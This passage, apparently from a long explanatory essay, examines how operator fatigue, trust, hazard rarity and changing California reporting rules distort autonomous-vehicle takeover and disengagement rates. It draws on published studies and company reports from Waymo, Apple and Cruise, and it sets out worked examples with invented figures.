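where $h_i$ is hours since the shift began and $s_i$ is hours since the last break. The terms $a$, $b$ and $c$ allow for cautious operators, difficult routes and busy times of day. A $\beta_1$ of −0.1 means that takeovers fall by about 10% with each hour of the shift, other things being equal. If everyone starts work at the same time, the model can't distinguish a long shift from a late hour, so the staggered starts are still necessary.

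Breaks provide a simpler test. If takeovers decline for two hours and then jump back up after a break, on the same route and in similar traffic, the operator is probably the cause, since a break wouldn't make the car drive worse.

Reaction times can support the same conclusion. They are clearest when the software requests the handover, because the log contains the times of both the alert and the response (three seconds apart in the Tempe operator's earlier handover). Operators don't have to judge the risk in these cases, so greater tolerance alone can't explain slower responses late in a shift. For takeovers that operators start themselves, a reviewer has to estimate from the video when the hazard first became visible.

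### Near misses without a takeover

A falling takeover count can mean that the drive got easier or that the operator became less ready to act. Near misses in which nobody took over can show which is more likely. An analyst might define these as encounters where the time to collision dropped below 1.5 seconds while the car stayed in autonomous mode. Operator C's run behind the cyclist would qualify, because the car didn't brake until 1.25 seconds from contact. These invented figures are per 10,000 miles:

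| Part of the shift | Takeovers | Near misses without a takeover |
|---|---:|---:|
| First two hours | 75 | 10 |
| Next two hours, with lighter traffic | 45 | 6 |
| Next two hours, with the same traffic and less alert operators | 45 | 22 |

Lighter traffic reduces takeovers and near misses by 40% each. Less alert operators also reduce takeovers by 40%, but near misses more than double because an alert operator would have intervened before many of those encounters became close. A rise from 10 to 22 near misses gives $z = 12/\sqrt{32} \approx 2.1$ on the test used earlier for changes in instructions, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

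The same figures show how longer shifts can look like better software. If operators drive for only two hours, this fleet reports 133 miles per takeover. If the company extends shifts to four hours and the operators become less alert in the second half, the fleet reports an average of 167 miles per takeover (60 takeovers per 10,000 miles), a 25% improvement even though the car and traffic are the same.

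Near misses are worth counting even when the takeover count is flat or rising, because sensitivity can fall in either case. Cabin video from each near miss helps to identify the cause. If the operator was looking at a phone, attention had lapsed. When the operator was watching the road, the video alone can't show whether they saw the danger and chose to wait, misjudged it, or were daydreaming.

Companies can do this check only if they keep recordings of the whole drive. A system that saves only the seconds around each takeover discards the encounters that a tired operator let pass.

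## Checking whether trust changed over the test period

An operator who stays alert to the end of every shift may still take over less often in June than in January after months of safe driving. As the machine improves and failures become rarer, operators come to expect none and wait longer before taking over. Comparing the machine with an earlier version removes differences between companies, and a careful team can also keep the routes, instructions and shift lengths the same, but these controls don't remove the change in operators' expectations.

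Even an ideal operator would raise the threshold as dangers became rarer. The earlier formula for the threshold with the lowest expected cost gave 1.25 for a car with 10 dangers in 1,000 encounters. With only 1 danger and the same costs, it gives 2.17.

| Car and operator | Takeovers in 10,000 miles | Miles per takeover | Missed dangers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 dangers, threshold 1.25 | 113.5 | 88 | 1.1 |
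| 1 danger, threshold 1.25 | 106.4 | 94 | 0.1 |
| 1 danger, threshold 2.17 | 15.6 | 640 | 0.4 |
| 10 dangers, threshold 2.17 | 21.1 | 473 | 3.7 |

A tenfold cut in dangers raises the rate only from 88 to 94 miles per takeover. The rest of the rise, to 640, comes from the operator sensibly taking over less readily in response. In the last row, the operator wrongly makes the same change when the car is as dangerous as before, and the published rate still improves more than fivefold.

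### Trust and rarity

Operators can become slower to take over for two reasons. They may come to trust the particular machine, believing, for example, that it will brake for a cyclist. They may also become less ready to call anything dangerous because they seldom encounter danger, an effect that occurs whether or not a machine is involved.

A takeover log can't separate the two. Suppose trust lowers the risk that an operator perceives in every encounter by an amount $b$. The operator then takes over when

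$$r(t) - b \geq \theta, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad r(t) \geq \theta + b,$$

which has the same effect as a threshold that is higher by $b$.

Events should affect operators' trust and their sense of how rare dangers are differently, though. A new software version gives operators a reason to trust the car less, even if dangers are as rare as before. A week of reckless traffic that the car handles well should make operators trust it more, but it also reminds them that dangers exist. Few fleets will have enough data to compare the effects of such events, so the best evidence for each mechanism comes from experiments.

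### Rare hazards on video

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the effect of rare hazards without any automation, so their participants had no machine to trust. Sixteen licensed drivers watched dashcam clips online. Each clip lasted 333 milliseconds and ended just before the driver who filmed it began to react. Participants pressed one key if they had seen a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, and another if they hadn't. A message then told them whether they were right. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips (50%) in one session and in 20 of 500 (4%) in the other, which took place on a different day.

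Participants missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% when hazards were rare. The response criterion, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the average harmless clip and the average hazardous one, rose from 0.24 to 0.99. Sensitivity did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53), so people could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic but needed stronger evidence before responding.

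The threshold, measured from the average harmless clip as in the worked example, rose from 1.36 to 2.17. The higher value happens to match the ideal operator's threshold in the table above. For the car in the worked example, with its 10 dangers, this increase would raise the rate from about 105 to 473 miles per takeover.

The shift wasn't simply carelessness, since an observer trying only to maximize correct answers would have shifted further than participants did, from a criterion of 0 in the first session to about 1.26 in the second. On a road, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the best threshold is lower throughout, but it still rises by the same amount as dangers become rarer.

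Kosovicheva and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. Letting people correct a hasty key press made little difference, as they still missed 18.0% of hazards when hazards were common and 34.1% when they were rare. In another experiment, 32 participants missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of the clips contained one, and 56.9% when 1% did. Half of these participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it had no significant effect. This is a fairly weak test of the warning, because the 1% session contained only five hazards and a single miss changed a person's miss rate by 20 percentage points.

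In that experiment, people's criterion changed by 0.63 between the two sessions if they started with the 10% session, and by 0.26 if they started with the 1% session. A test programme normally follows the 10%-first order, because the car fails often at the start and rarely later.

A safety operator sees much more than a third of a second of road and can get hurt, so the shift may not be the same size in trials. But high stakes don't reliably prevent the shift. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that experts who read medical images also miss rare abnormalities.

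### What operators learn afterwards

The effect of rarity depended on feedback. Two more groups of 16 people did the same task, one with feedback only after missed hazards and one with no feedback on individual clips:

| Feedback | Misses, hazards in 50% / 4% of clips | Criterion, hazards in 50% / 4% of clips |
|---|---:|---:|
| After every clip | 18.2% / 39.7% | 0.24 / 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% / 25.6% | 0.12 / 0.52 |
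| None | 23.6% / 26.6% | 0.33 / 0.46 |

Without feedback, neither misses nor the criterion differed significantly between the sessions.

Rarity can even have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually cut the share from the blue half of the range from 50% to 6%. The students then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer shades blue. People's concepts of threatening faces and unethical research proposals also widened when examples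 became rarer.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two opposite results and traced the difference to feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right discover that targets are rare and become more reluctant to report them, while people without this feedback may broaden what they count as a target.

This suggests that the same improvement in a car could produce different trends in two fleets. If supervisors tell operators which takeovers were unneeded, the operators will learn that most were, and will probably wait longer as failures become rarer. The intervention rate will then overstate the car's progress. Operators who get no feedback may start to treat a slightly late brake or a jerky turn as a failure, because worse ones no longer happen. Their rate could stay flat while the car improves. This prediction is less certain, because the dashcam participants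 without feedback didn't become more ready to report hazards. A pedestrian in the road is harder to redefine than a purple dot, but discomfort is easier to redefine, so the effect seems most likely for takeovers that operators make because they dislike how the car is driving.

Operators also get feedback from what happens on the road, and it mostly encourages them to wait. At a threshold of 1.5, the operator in the worked example lets about 925 encounters pass, and 99.8% of them are harmless. Operators learn less from a takeover, because it ends the manoeuvre before they can see what the car would have done. So operators may drift towards later takeovers even if their fleet gives them no formal feedback.

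An analyst should therefore find out whether and when the company began reviewing takeovers, and which operators received the results. A company that shows operators their unneeded takeovers should also show them the dangers they missed. In the dashcam experiments, people who were told only about their misses overlooked 25.6% of the rare hazards, compared with 39.7% for people who got feedback on every answer, though the groups were small and made up of different people.

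### Drivers who watched and did not act

Trust can stop people from acting on a danger they have seen. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

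In the first experiment, the automated car braked for the object. Only one of 30 drivers steered before it braked, and one was asleep. In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and reminders kept the drivers' attention on the road. Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object although they were looking at it. Sixty of the 76 had been trained on the car's limitations, including obstacles it wouldn't detect, and 16 of those 60 crashed. Reminders to hold the steering wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who got these reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not get them.

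Several of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They rated their trust in it at an average of 6.2 out of 7, while the others gave 3.8. But the drivers gave these ratings afterwards and may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. Some also suspected hitting the object on a test track wouldn't be dangerous. Every driver met the obstacle after half an hour, so the experiments can't show how many would have reacted after two minutes. They do show that watching the road isn't enough, which matters for any company that relies on cabin cameras to prove its operators are supervising.

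Researchers can also try to change trust directly through what they tell people beforehand. In one experiment, 40 people received introductory information meant either to raise or to lower their trust in an automated car, then spent 17 minutes with it on a highway. Everyone met the same three situations, two in which a takeover was optional and one in which it was necessary to avoid a collision, so the car couldn't explain a difference in takeovers between the groups. A company could test its own briefings the same way, giving half its operators the usual briefing about a new release and the rest a more neutral one. Earlier studies cited in *Do you trust me?* (2023) linked lower trust to more driver-initiated takeovers, so an enthusiastic briefing could lower the takeover count even if the new software drives no better. An analyst should ask to see what managers told operators about each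 version.

It is harder to tell whether drivers trust a system when trust isn't measured directly. *Do you trust me?* describes an experiment in which most drivers, after a couple of hours on public roads, did not intervene when a seemingly automated car swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust. But the car was already avoiding the hazard, so a driver without much trust could also have seen no reason to step in. It would also be circular to infer trust from the lack of takeovers and then use that trust to explain the lack.

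### Trust in the California reports

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar inference from California's disengagement reports for September 2014 to November 2015. They reasoned that drivers who see many automatic disengagements will trust the car less and choose to take over more often. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported automatic and manual disengagements separately. The monthly rates of the two types had a correlation of 0.73, which rose to 0.82 with cumulative totals. The researchers attributed the link mainly to trust.

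The correlation could easily come from mixing two very different companies. Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. If two equally large groups of months have averages $D$ standard deviations apart on both measures, and no correlation at all within either group, the pooled correlation is

$$r = \frac{D^2/4}{1 + D^2/4}.$$

A gap of 3.3 standard deviations between companies is enough to produce a correlation of 0.73 in the pooled data. Dixit and colleagues report only the pooled correlation, so it isn't clear whether there is any correlation within each company.

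A link within one company wouldn't prove much either, because a poor software version or a month of difficult streets will produce both more alarms and more situations in which a driver ought to take over. The higher cumulative correlation adds little, because running totals change slowly and two falling series usually correlate well. Dixit and colleagues considered the cumulative correlation relevant because drivers gain experience over time, but the totals cover whole companies rather than individual drivers.

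Google's reporting rules weaken the case further. The company reported a manual disengagement only if safe operation had required it. It reported 69. Its simulations indicated that 13 of these would have ended in a collision, and it considered the other 56 safety-critical too. Trust should mainly affect precautionary takeovers, and Google had already excluded those from its count.

Trust may well have influenced these drivers, but the reports can't show it. A better test would compare how often the same operator took over manually on the last lap before an automatic disengagement and the first lap after it, with the same route and software. If manual takeovers increase after the car has failed, lower trust is a plausible reason.

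Reaction times to alerts offer slightly better evidence, since the car has already requested the takeover. Dixit and colleagues found that these times increased with a company's cumulative miles, with correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, added another year of reports and found correlations of 0.19 and 0.11. They concluded that drivers become less alert as the system improves. But cumulative miles account for only 1% to 4% of the variation in reaction times, and the two studies share most of their data. The miles are again the company's total, so they don't measure how much experience each driver had.

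### Whose learning curve?

In Vay's remote-driving study, safety drivers supervised human trainees instead of a machine. Hans and Adamy found that the intervention rate fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off, and they attributed the fall to the trainees' learning. The safety drivers' growing trust could also explain part of it. The almost eightfold fall isn't large enough to rule this out, because in the worked example raising the takeover threshold by one standard deviation cut the rate nearly sevenfold.

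The reasons for the interventions provide a rough test. A stop sign or a lane line gives the safety driver a fairly clear standard, whereas the right moment to step in for another road user is a matter of judgement. If growing trust explained most of the fall, interventions for other road users should have fallen the most. These rates follow from the paper's percentages and distances:

| Reason for intervention | Per 100 km, under 200 km of experience | Per 100 km, 200–800 km of experience | Reduction |
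|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor reaction to other road users or obstacles | 1.19 | 0.20 | 6 times |
| Braking too late for signs or signals | 0.65 | 0.08 | 8 times |
| Leaving the lane | 0.82 | 0.07 | 12 times |

They fell the least, which supports the explanation that the trainees learned. The evidence is modest because the last two figures in the middle column are based on eight and seven interventions. Trust could also have made safety drivers more patient about all three.

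Vay's data selection doesn't settle whether the safety drivers' trust changed. The study kept only interventions in which the safety driver had responded appropriately to a trainee's error. That removes many precautionary takeovers, but if a relaxed safety driver let a small error pass, there would be no intervention to review. The limitations section lists trainees' workload and awareness of their surroundings as factors the study ignored, but it doesn't mention the safety drivers' trust.

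Vay could check this by recording how many kilometres each pair had driven together and occasionally swapping the safety driver. If a safety driver new to an experienced trainee intervenes more often than the usual one, familiarity explains part of the fall in interventions.

### Drift between software releases

A test car doesn't have to be a human trainee who improves every day. Between releases its software usually stays the same, so a steady fall in takeovers on the same routes needs another explanation. In this invented example, a fleet drives 10,000 miles a week and receives a new release after four weeks:

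| Weeks since release | Takeovers, release A | Takeovers, release B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 80 | 78 |
| Second | 72 | 70 |
| Third | 65 | 63 |
| Fourth | 58 | 57 |

The rate improves from 125 miles per takeover in the first week to 175 in the last, a 40% gain, but almost all of the improvement happens while the software is unchanged. Comparing the last week of A with the first week of B would make the new release look a third worse. The fair comparison matches weeks by how long each release had been in testing, and it shows hardly any difference, with 275 takeovers for A and 268 for B.

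To check whether the drift is more than chance, the analyst can pool the releases. The first weeks have 158 takeovers in total and the fourth weeks have 115, which gives $z = 43/\sqrt{273} \approx 2.6$ on the test used earlier. A difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. With more releases, the analyst can add the number of weeks since release to the regression described for fatigue. In this example, the coefficient on weeks would be about −0.1, or about 10% fewer takeovers each week.

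Trust isn't the only possible cause. Engineers may have updated the maps or changed settings without calling it a release, so the analyst needs a log of every change. Traffic may have become lighter, which the company can check by giving half the fleet the release two weeks after the other half. Operators may also have learned which of the car's odd behaviours are harmless, which improves their sensitivity. As with fatigue, near misses without a takeover help distinguish the explanations. They should increase if operators have become more tolerant, but not if they have become better at recognising danger.

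Comparing weeks of the same age works only if operators become equally cautious again after each release. If they keep some of their trust each time, it will build up over the year without showing in the comparison. Comparing them with new operators can reveal the buildup. Suppose operators who started in January averaged 100 miles per takeover in their first month and 200 in June, while a group that started in June with the same training averaged 110. Comparing the two groups' first months suggests that the car improved by about 10%. The gap between 110 and 200 comes from experience with the car, through trust, rarity or skill. If takeovers occur independently, about 3,400 miles in each group would be enough to detect that gap, but confirming the 10% improvement would take more than 90,000 miles in each. The June beginners may also have heard good things about the car, in which case it improved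 by less than 10%.

### Resets after an update or a crash

A sudden rise in takeovers after an update may mean the new software is worse or that operators have become wary of it. If the rise fades within days and nobody has changed the software again, wariness is more likely. The cause can be easier to identify after a crash, because the fleet may keep driving the same version. If weekly takeovers increase from 60 to 95 with the same software and routes, the operators have probably lowered their thresholds. But managers often respond to a crash with new instructions, shorter shifts or a second person in the car, so the analyst needs the date of each change. News of another company's crash is useful because it may worry operators before their own managers change anything.

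Published field data on such resets seem to be lacking, and experiments suggest that the resets can be brief. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people in a driving simulator to rate their trust eight times during each 15-minute drive. In one drive, the automated car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust ratings fell by about a third after the first swerve. When the swerves came early in the drive, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second one ended, and it recovered fully before the drive was over.

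These people were free to watch videos and had no accident, so a safety operator may stay wary for longer after a real failure. But one failure doesn't necessarily prepare people for a different one. In the second test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

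A reset that lasts an hour could be missed in weekly totals. Plotting takeovers against the miles each operator has driven since the last update, failure or crash helps, with short intervals at the start. At each break, operators can also answer Ebinger and colleagues' single question, which asks how much they currently trust the system on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings don't measure the takeover threshold. But if they rise from week to week while takeovers fall and the software stays the same, growing trust becomes a much more likely explanation for the fall.

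## Judging published rates from different companies and sites

Most people who compare intervention rates work outside the companies and can't find out what managers told the operators, how long the shifts lasted or when each software release arrived. They have a count, a number of miles and perhaps a sentence about each event. Companies filed yearly disengagement reports in California until 2026, and this large public collection shows how misleading such figures can be.

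### The old California rule

Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, companies had to report a driver's takeover only when safe operation "requires" it. They also had to state who or what ended autonomous mode.

Whether Operator A's takeover had to be reported depended on how one read the word "requires". A did not need to brake for the cyclist, so a strict reader would leave the takeover out, though a more generous reader could argue that A had to act on what was visible. The rule gave no method for deciding. Even the regulator, the California DMV, later described the rule more broadly than its text allows, writing that companies had been required to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode".

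The published count therefore depended on both the operator's threshold for taking over and office staff's later decision about which takeovers to report.

Companies also gave the type of road for each disengagement but reported miles only by vehicle and month, so nobody can calculate a separate rate for freeways. In 2016, 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements happened on streets and none on freeways or interstates, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017). The cars may have performed very well on freeways, or they may have rarely driven there, since Waymo did most of its driving on surface streets in and around Mountain View.

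The California DMV describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and commercial service. Nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 had no driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dividing all the miles by all the disengagements therefore includes 4.192 million miles in which no safety operator could have taken over.

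### What companies chose to report

Waymo's cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. In its 2016 report, quoted in Electronic Design, the company said its drivers took over if they had any doubt about safety, and sometimes just to give a smoother ride. According to Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo then simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and reported only the cases where the car would have done something unsafe.

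Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. If the full count of "many thousands" was only 3,000, Waymo reported about 4% of them, and counting all of them would have given one every 212 miles.

A filter like this makes the published rate less sensitive to the operators' thresholds. A perfect filter would keep only the takeovers in dangerous encounters. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 would then change the rate from about 1,190 to 2,000 miles per takeover, a factor of 1.7 instead of 6.7. The rate would still look better with the tolerant operator, because a danger that the operator misses produces no takeover to simulate.

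Apple changed its counting in the middle of 2018. AppleInsider describes a letter in which Jamie Waydo, a senior director at the company, explained the change to the DMV. Until June, Apple reported every manual takeover and every software disengagement. From July it reported only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. The last column follows from the letter's figures:

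| Period | What Apple counted | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Everything | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | Important ones only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

Apple's intervention rate improved about 6,200-fold from one period to the next. Its software may have improved that summer, but not by nearly that much. Many of the early takeovers were also mandatory, for construction zones and approaching emergency vehicles, much like Aurora's policy disengagements.

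Journalists mostly quoted a third figure for Apple, 1.1 miles per disengagement. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) presents this as the rate on the full data, but the figure combines periods with two different counting rules. Nearly all the disengagements come from the months when Apple counted every one, while about 70% of the miles come from the months when it counted only some.

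Apple's later figures are just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2021) reported 118 miles per disengagement for 2019 and 145 for 2020. The 2019 figure looks like a hundredfold improvement on 1.1 but a 17-fold decline from 2,005. Waydo had expected future reports to focus on important disengagements, so either the cars did much worse in 2019, they drove harder routes, or Apple widened the category again, and the published rates are not enough to tell which.

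Apple had only 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles and then 130 in 18,805, a rise from 118 to 145 miles per disengagement. Fortune took this as a sign of better technology, but a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if nothing had changed and the disengagements were independent.

Some companies weren't running a general test programme. Bosch's rate in 2016 was about 7,500 times Waymo's, but its three cars covered only 983 miles. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Harris that so many disengagements in so few miles suggested that engineers occasionally took a car out to collect data for a particular project. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all from four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

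### The 2018 ranking

For 2018, Digital Trends listed Waymo at 11,017 miles per disengagement, Cruise (then owned by General Motors) at 5,205 and Apple at 1.1, and called Waymo's result the best performance. Waymo's figure is 2.1 times Cruise's and about ten thousand times Apple's.

Chance doesn't explain the gap between Waymo and Cruise. Their miles imply about 115 disengagements for Waymo and 86 for Cruise, so if the events were independent, the true ratio probably lies between 1.6 and 2.8. A difference in takeover thresholds could explain it, though. The table shows how far the threshold in the worked example would have to rise from 1.5 to produce various gaps between identical cars on identical roads:

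| Gap in miles per takeover | Rise in threshold (standard deviations) | Dangers the operator misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 16% |
| 2.1 times (Waymo and Cruise) | 0.4 | 28% |
| 5.5 times (Waymo and Apple's important disengagements) | 0.9 | 46% |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 93% |
| 10,000 times (Waymo and Apple's headline figure) | 4.2 | 99.9% |

A rise of 0.4 is small; in the dashcam experiments, making hazards rarer raised people's thresholds by twice that. If both companies had filtered out every unneeded takeover, the threshold would have to rise by about 1.3 to produce the same gap, which is less likely but not absurd. The companies might also have filtered their takeovers differently. Brad Templeton, a commentator on self-driving cars, complains in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that companies don't give details of how they sort their disengagements.

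The threshold can't explain a ten-thousandfold gap. An operator tolerant enough to produce one would act in only about one of every 1,300 dangerous encounters. If dangers were as common as in the worked example, Waymo would have had around 1,270 collisions in its 1.27 million miles, too many to go unnoticed.

Differences in takeover threshold invalidate close comparisons much more easily than comparisons with huge gaps. But a huge gap isn't necessarily good evidence about the cars either. Counting only Apple's important disengagements cuts its gap with Waymo from a factor of about 10,000 to a factor of 5.5, which is small enough for the threshold to explain.

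Two years later, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise, the two leaders. In the worked example, a threshold shift of 0.03 standard deviations produced the same 5% difference, so the gap is too small to rank the two companies.

### What California collects instead

On 28 April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several other measures. The closest successor is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. This includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

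Companies must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure. They can no longer leave a failure out just because a simulation predicts it would have ended harmlessly.

The California DMV wanted data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". Companies had pressed for the change in reporting. They opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and the department agreed.

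The new definition should remove most of operator A's takeovers, because a car that is about to brake normally has not malfunctioned. The count still depends on human judgement. An operator has to notice the failure and act on it, so a tolerant operator who lets a degraded car carry on creates nothing to report. Someone at the company then has to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. If the software misjudges a cyclist's speed while every sensor and computer works as designed, one company might call that a malfunction, while another might call it a known limitation and report nothing.

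Hard-braking counts also depend on when the operator takes over, although they look more objective. Companies report an event if the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. On such a road, operator C's run behind the cyclist would be reported because C let the car brake. Operators A and B braked before the car could, so their runs in the same car would not be reported.

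Hard-braking counts and takeover counts can therefore move in opposite directions when a threshold changes:

| Measure | What triggers a report | Likely effect if operators wait longer |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction | Fewer reports |
| Hard braking | The automated system brakes harder than the limit | More reports |
| Collision | A crash that meets the federal reporting criteria | More reports |
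| Immobilisation | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane | None, as no operator is on board |

If a company's system failures fall while its hard braking increases over similar miles and roads, its operators may be waiting longer to take over. New software could produce the same pattern, so the pattern is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that operators are waiting longer. A developer can also lower the hard-braking count by making the car brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, which is below the threshold for counting.

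Each braking report includes the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking was triggered. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision, which readers can use to judge how late a car reacts. Operators still influence which events are in the data, because they may take over before the car brakes in the cases where it would have reacted latest.

Immobilisations involve remote staff rather than safety operators. The California State Assembly describes them as stops in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Staff who quickly give up on remote advice and send a driver could therefore report more immobilisations than staff who keep trying. Cars that the public can buy or ride in involve "fallback-ready users" instead. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a user as a person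 in the driver's seat who must respond to requests to intervene and to obvious failures. A failure enters the data when this user takes over, and the user may have no training as a safety operator.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) starts monthly reporting on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due on 30 September, and collision reports were due immediately. The last annual disengagement reports end in November 2025, so the old and new series don't overlap. Nobody can check how many old disengagements correspond to one new system failure, so a chart that joins the two series would be meaningless.

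System-failure reports now include coordinates precise to about 11 metres, so readers can sort failures by street. But the mileage reports give only each vehicle's total, divided between testing with and without a driver, so readers still cannot calculate a separate failure rate for freeways.

### Different streets and different caution

A new site changes how many hazards the machine encounters, and it can also change how willing operators are to wait before taking over. Busy streets have more encounters per mile. If a city street has twice as many encounters of every kind per mile as a suburban one, the same car and operator will average half as many miles per takeover.

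Miles per takeover depends on speed. An operator who takes over once every two hours will average 24 miles per takeover in a city at 12 mph and 120 on a freeway at 60 mph, even though the hourly rate is the same.

Operators also have good reason to be more cautious at higher speeds, because crash energy quadruples when speed doubles. Suppose the harm from a missed danger quadruples too, while the encounters stay the same. The earlier formula for the threshold with the lowest expected loss then gives 0.69 instead of 1.25, and miles per takeover fall from 88 to about 40. The rate falls because a sensible operator accepts less risk, even though the car handles as many encounters safely as before.

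Local law can have a similar effect. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when its car appears to break a traffic rule. If managers respond by asking operators to step in before the car breaks a rule, takeovers will increase in California but not in a state without such notices. Emergency officials can also close an area to automated cars, and the company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV. An operator who drives out manually adds a takeover unrelated to how well the car drives.

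On unfamiliar streets, operators don't yet know which junctions the car handles badly or where children come out of school. They may take over early for the first few weeks and wait longer before intervening later on. The software may also be adapting to those streets through new maps and updates, so a rise in the intervention rate after a move can reflect either the operators' caution or the software's performance.

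Waymo's report for 2021 shows how these causes get mixed up. The company's miles per disengagement dropped sharply, which it attributed to its new Jaguar-based vehicle. Waymo had also moved much of its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where the streets are more complex. 4brad concludes that the figures can't show how much harder San Francisco was, because the vehicle and the city changed together. For the same reason, they can't show whether the operators became more cautious there.

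The Robot Report noted that some critics in 2019 wanted to weight the California data by how difficult the driving was. Weights based on takeovers would reflect the operators' caution as well as the hazards.

Robot trials at different sites are also hard to compare. The tunnel experiment found that the tunnel strongly affected when people stepped in, but each tunnel had its own layout and its own planned problem, so the result combines the effect of the situation with any change in people's caution. The California reports don't separate the two either. Conditions vary less from day to day for an automated shuttle that repeats one short loop, but two shuttles on different loops are no easier to compare than two cities.

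A company with two sites can get closer to an answer by swapping some of its operators. These invented figures are miles per takeover with the same vehicle and software:

| Operators | City A | City B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Based in city A | 200 | 100 |
| Based in city B | 120 | 60 |

The published rates would be 200 miles per takeover in city A and 60 in city B, a 3.3-fold gap. In the swap, both groups of operators go half as far between takeovers in city B as in city A, and the A group goes 1.7 times as far as the B group in either city. The company should leave out each visitor's first weeks, when unfamiliar streets may make them unusually cautious. Even then, part of the halving in city B could come from streets that make every operator more cautious. Near misses without a takeover, which the fatigue checks also use, can help show whether city B is more hazardous.

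### Where a published rate is still useful

A company's own trend is usually better evidence than a ranking. Waymo (2019) reported 5,595 miles per disengagement for 2017 and 11,017 for 2018, and took this as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. The rates are based on about 63 and 115 disengagements, so the improvement is too large to be chance. But it is about the same size as the gap between Waymo and Cruise, so a rise of 0.4 in the operators' takeover threshold could produce it. Waymo's test miles in the state also more than tripled in 2018, which probably meant new operators and new streets.

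Automotive Fleet compares Waymo's reports for 2015 and 2016, which list 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles and then 124 in 635,868 miles, a fall in the rate to about a quarter. This trend would be much more convincing with the same operators on the same routes, but reviewing individual events also helps. According to Harris, the number of disengagements that would have ended in a collision without the driver, as judged by simulation, fell from 13 to nine. Per mile, that is a fall to a little under half, and with only 22 such events it could still be chance. The cars probably did improve, but the simulated collisions suggest a smaller improvement than the disengagement rate does.

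Walker Smith also asked whether Waymo's cars could have handled the software-initiated disengagements on their own, for example by pulling over. A disengagement count doesn't distinguish a car that could have parked safely from one that would have kept driving despite the problem.

Individual disengagements are useful even if the rate isn't. Dmitri Dolgov, then the head of Waymo's self-driving technology, wrote that the company could build hundreds or thousands of simulated scenarios from one disengagement. Templeton suggests classifying disengagements by what the simulation shows, from contact of varying severity, through traffic violations and excessive caution, to misplaced concern by the driver. If companies published a count for each class, readers could exclude disengagements caused by misplaced concern or driver breaks. Templeton doubts that companies would all measure these the same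 way without audits, and warns against any score that penalizes drivers for being careful.

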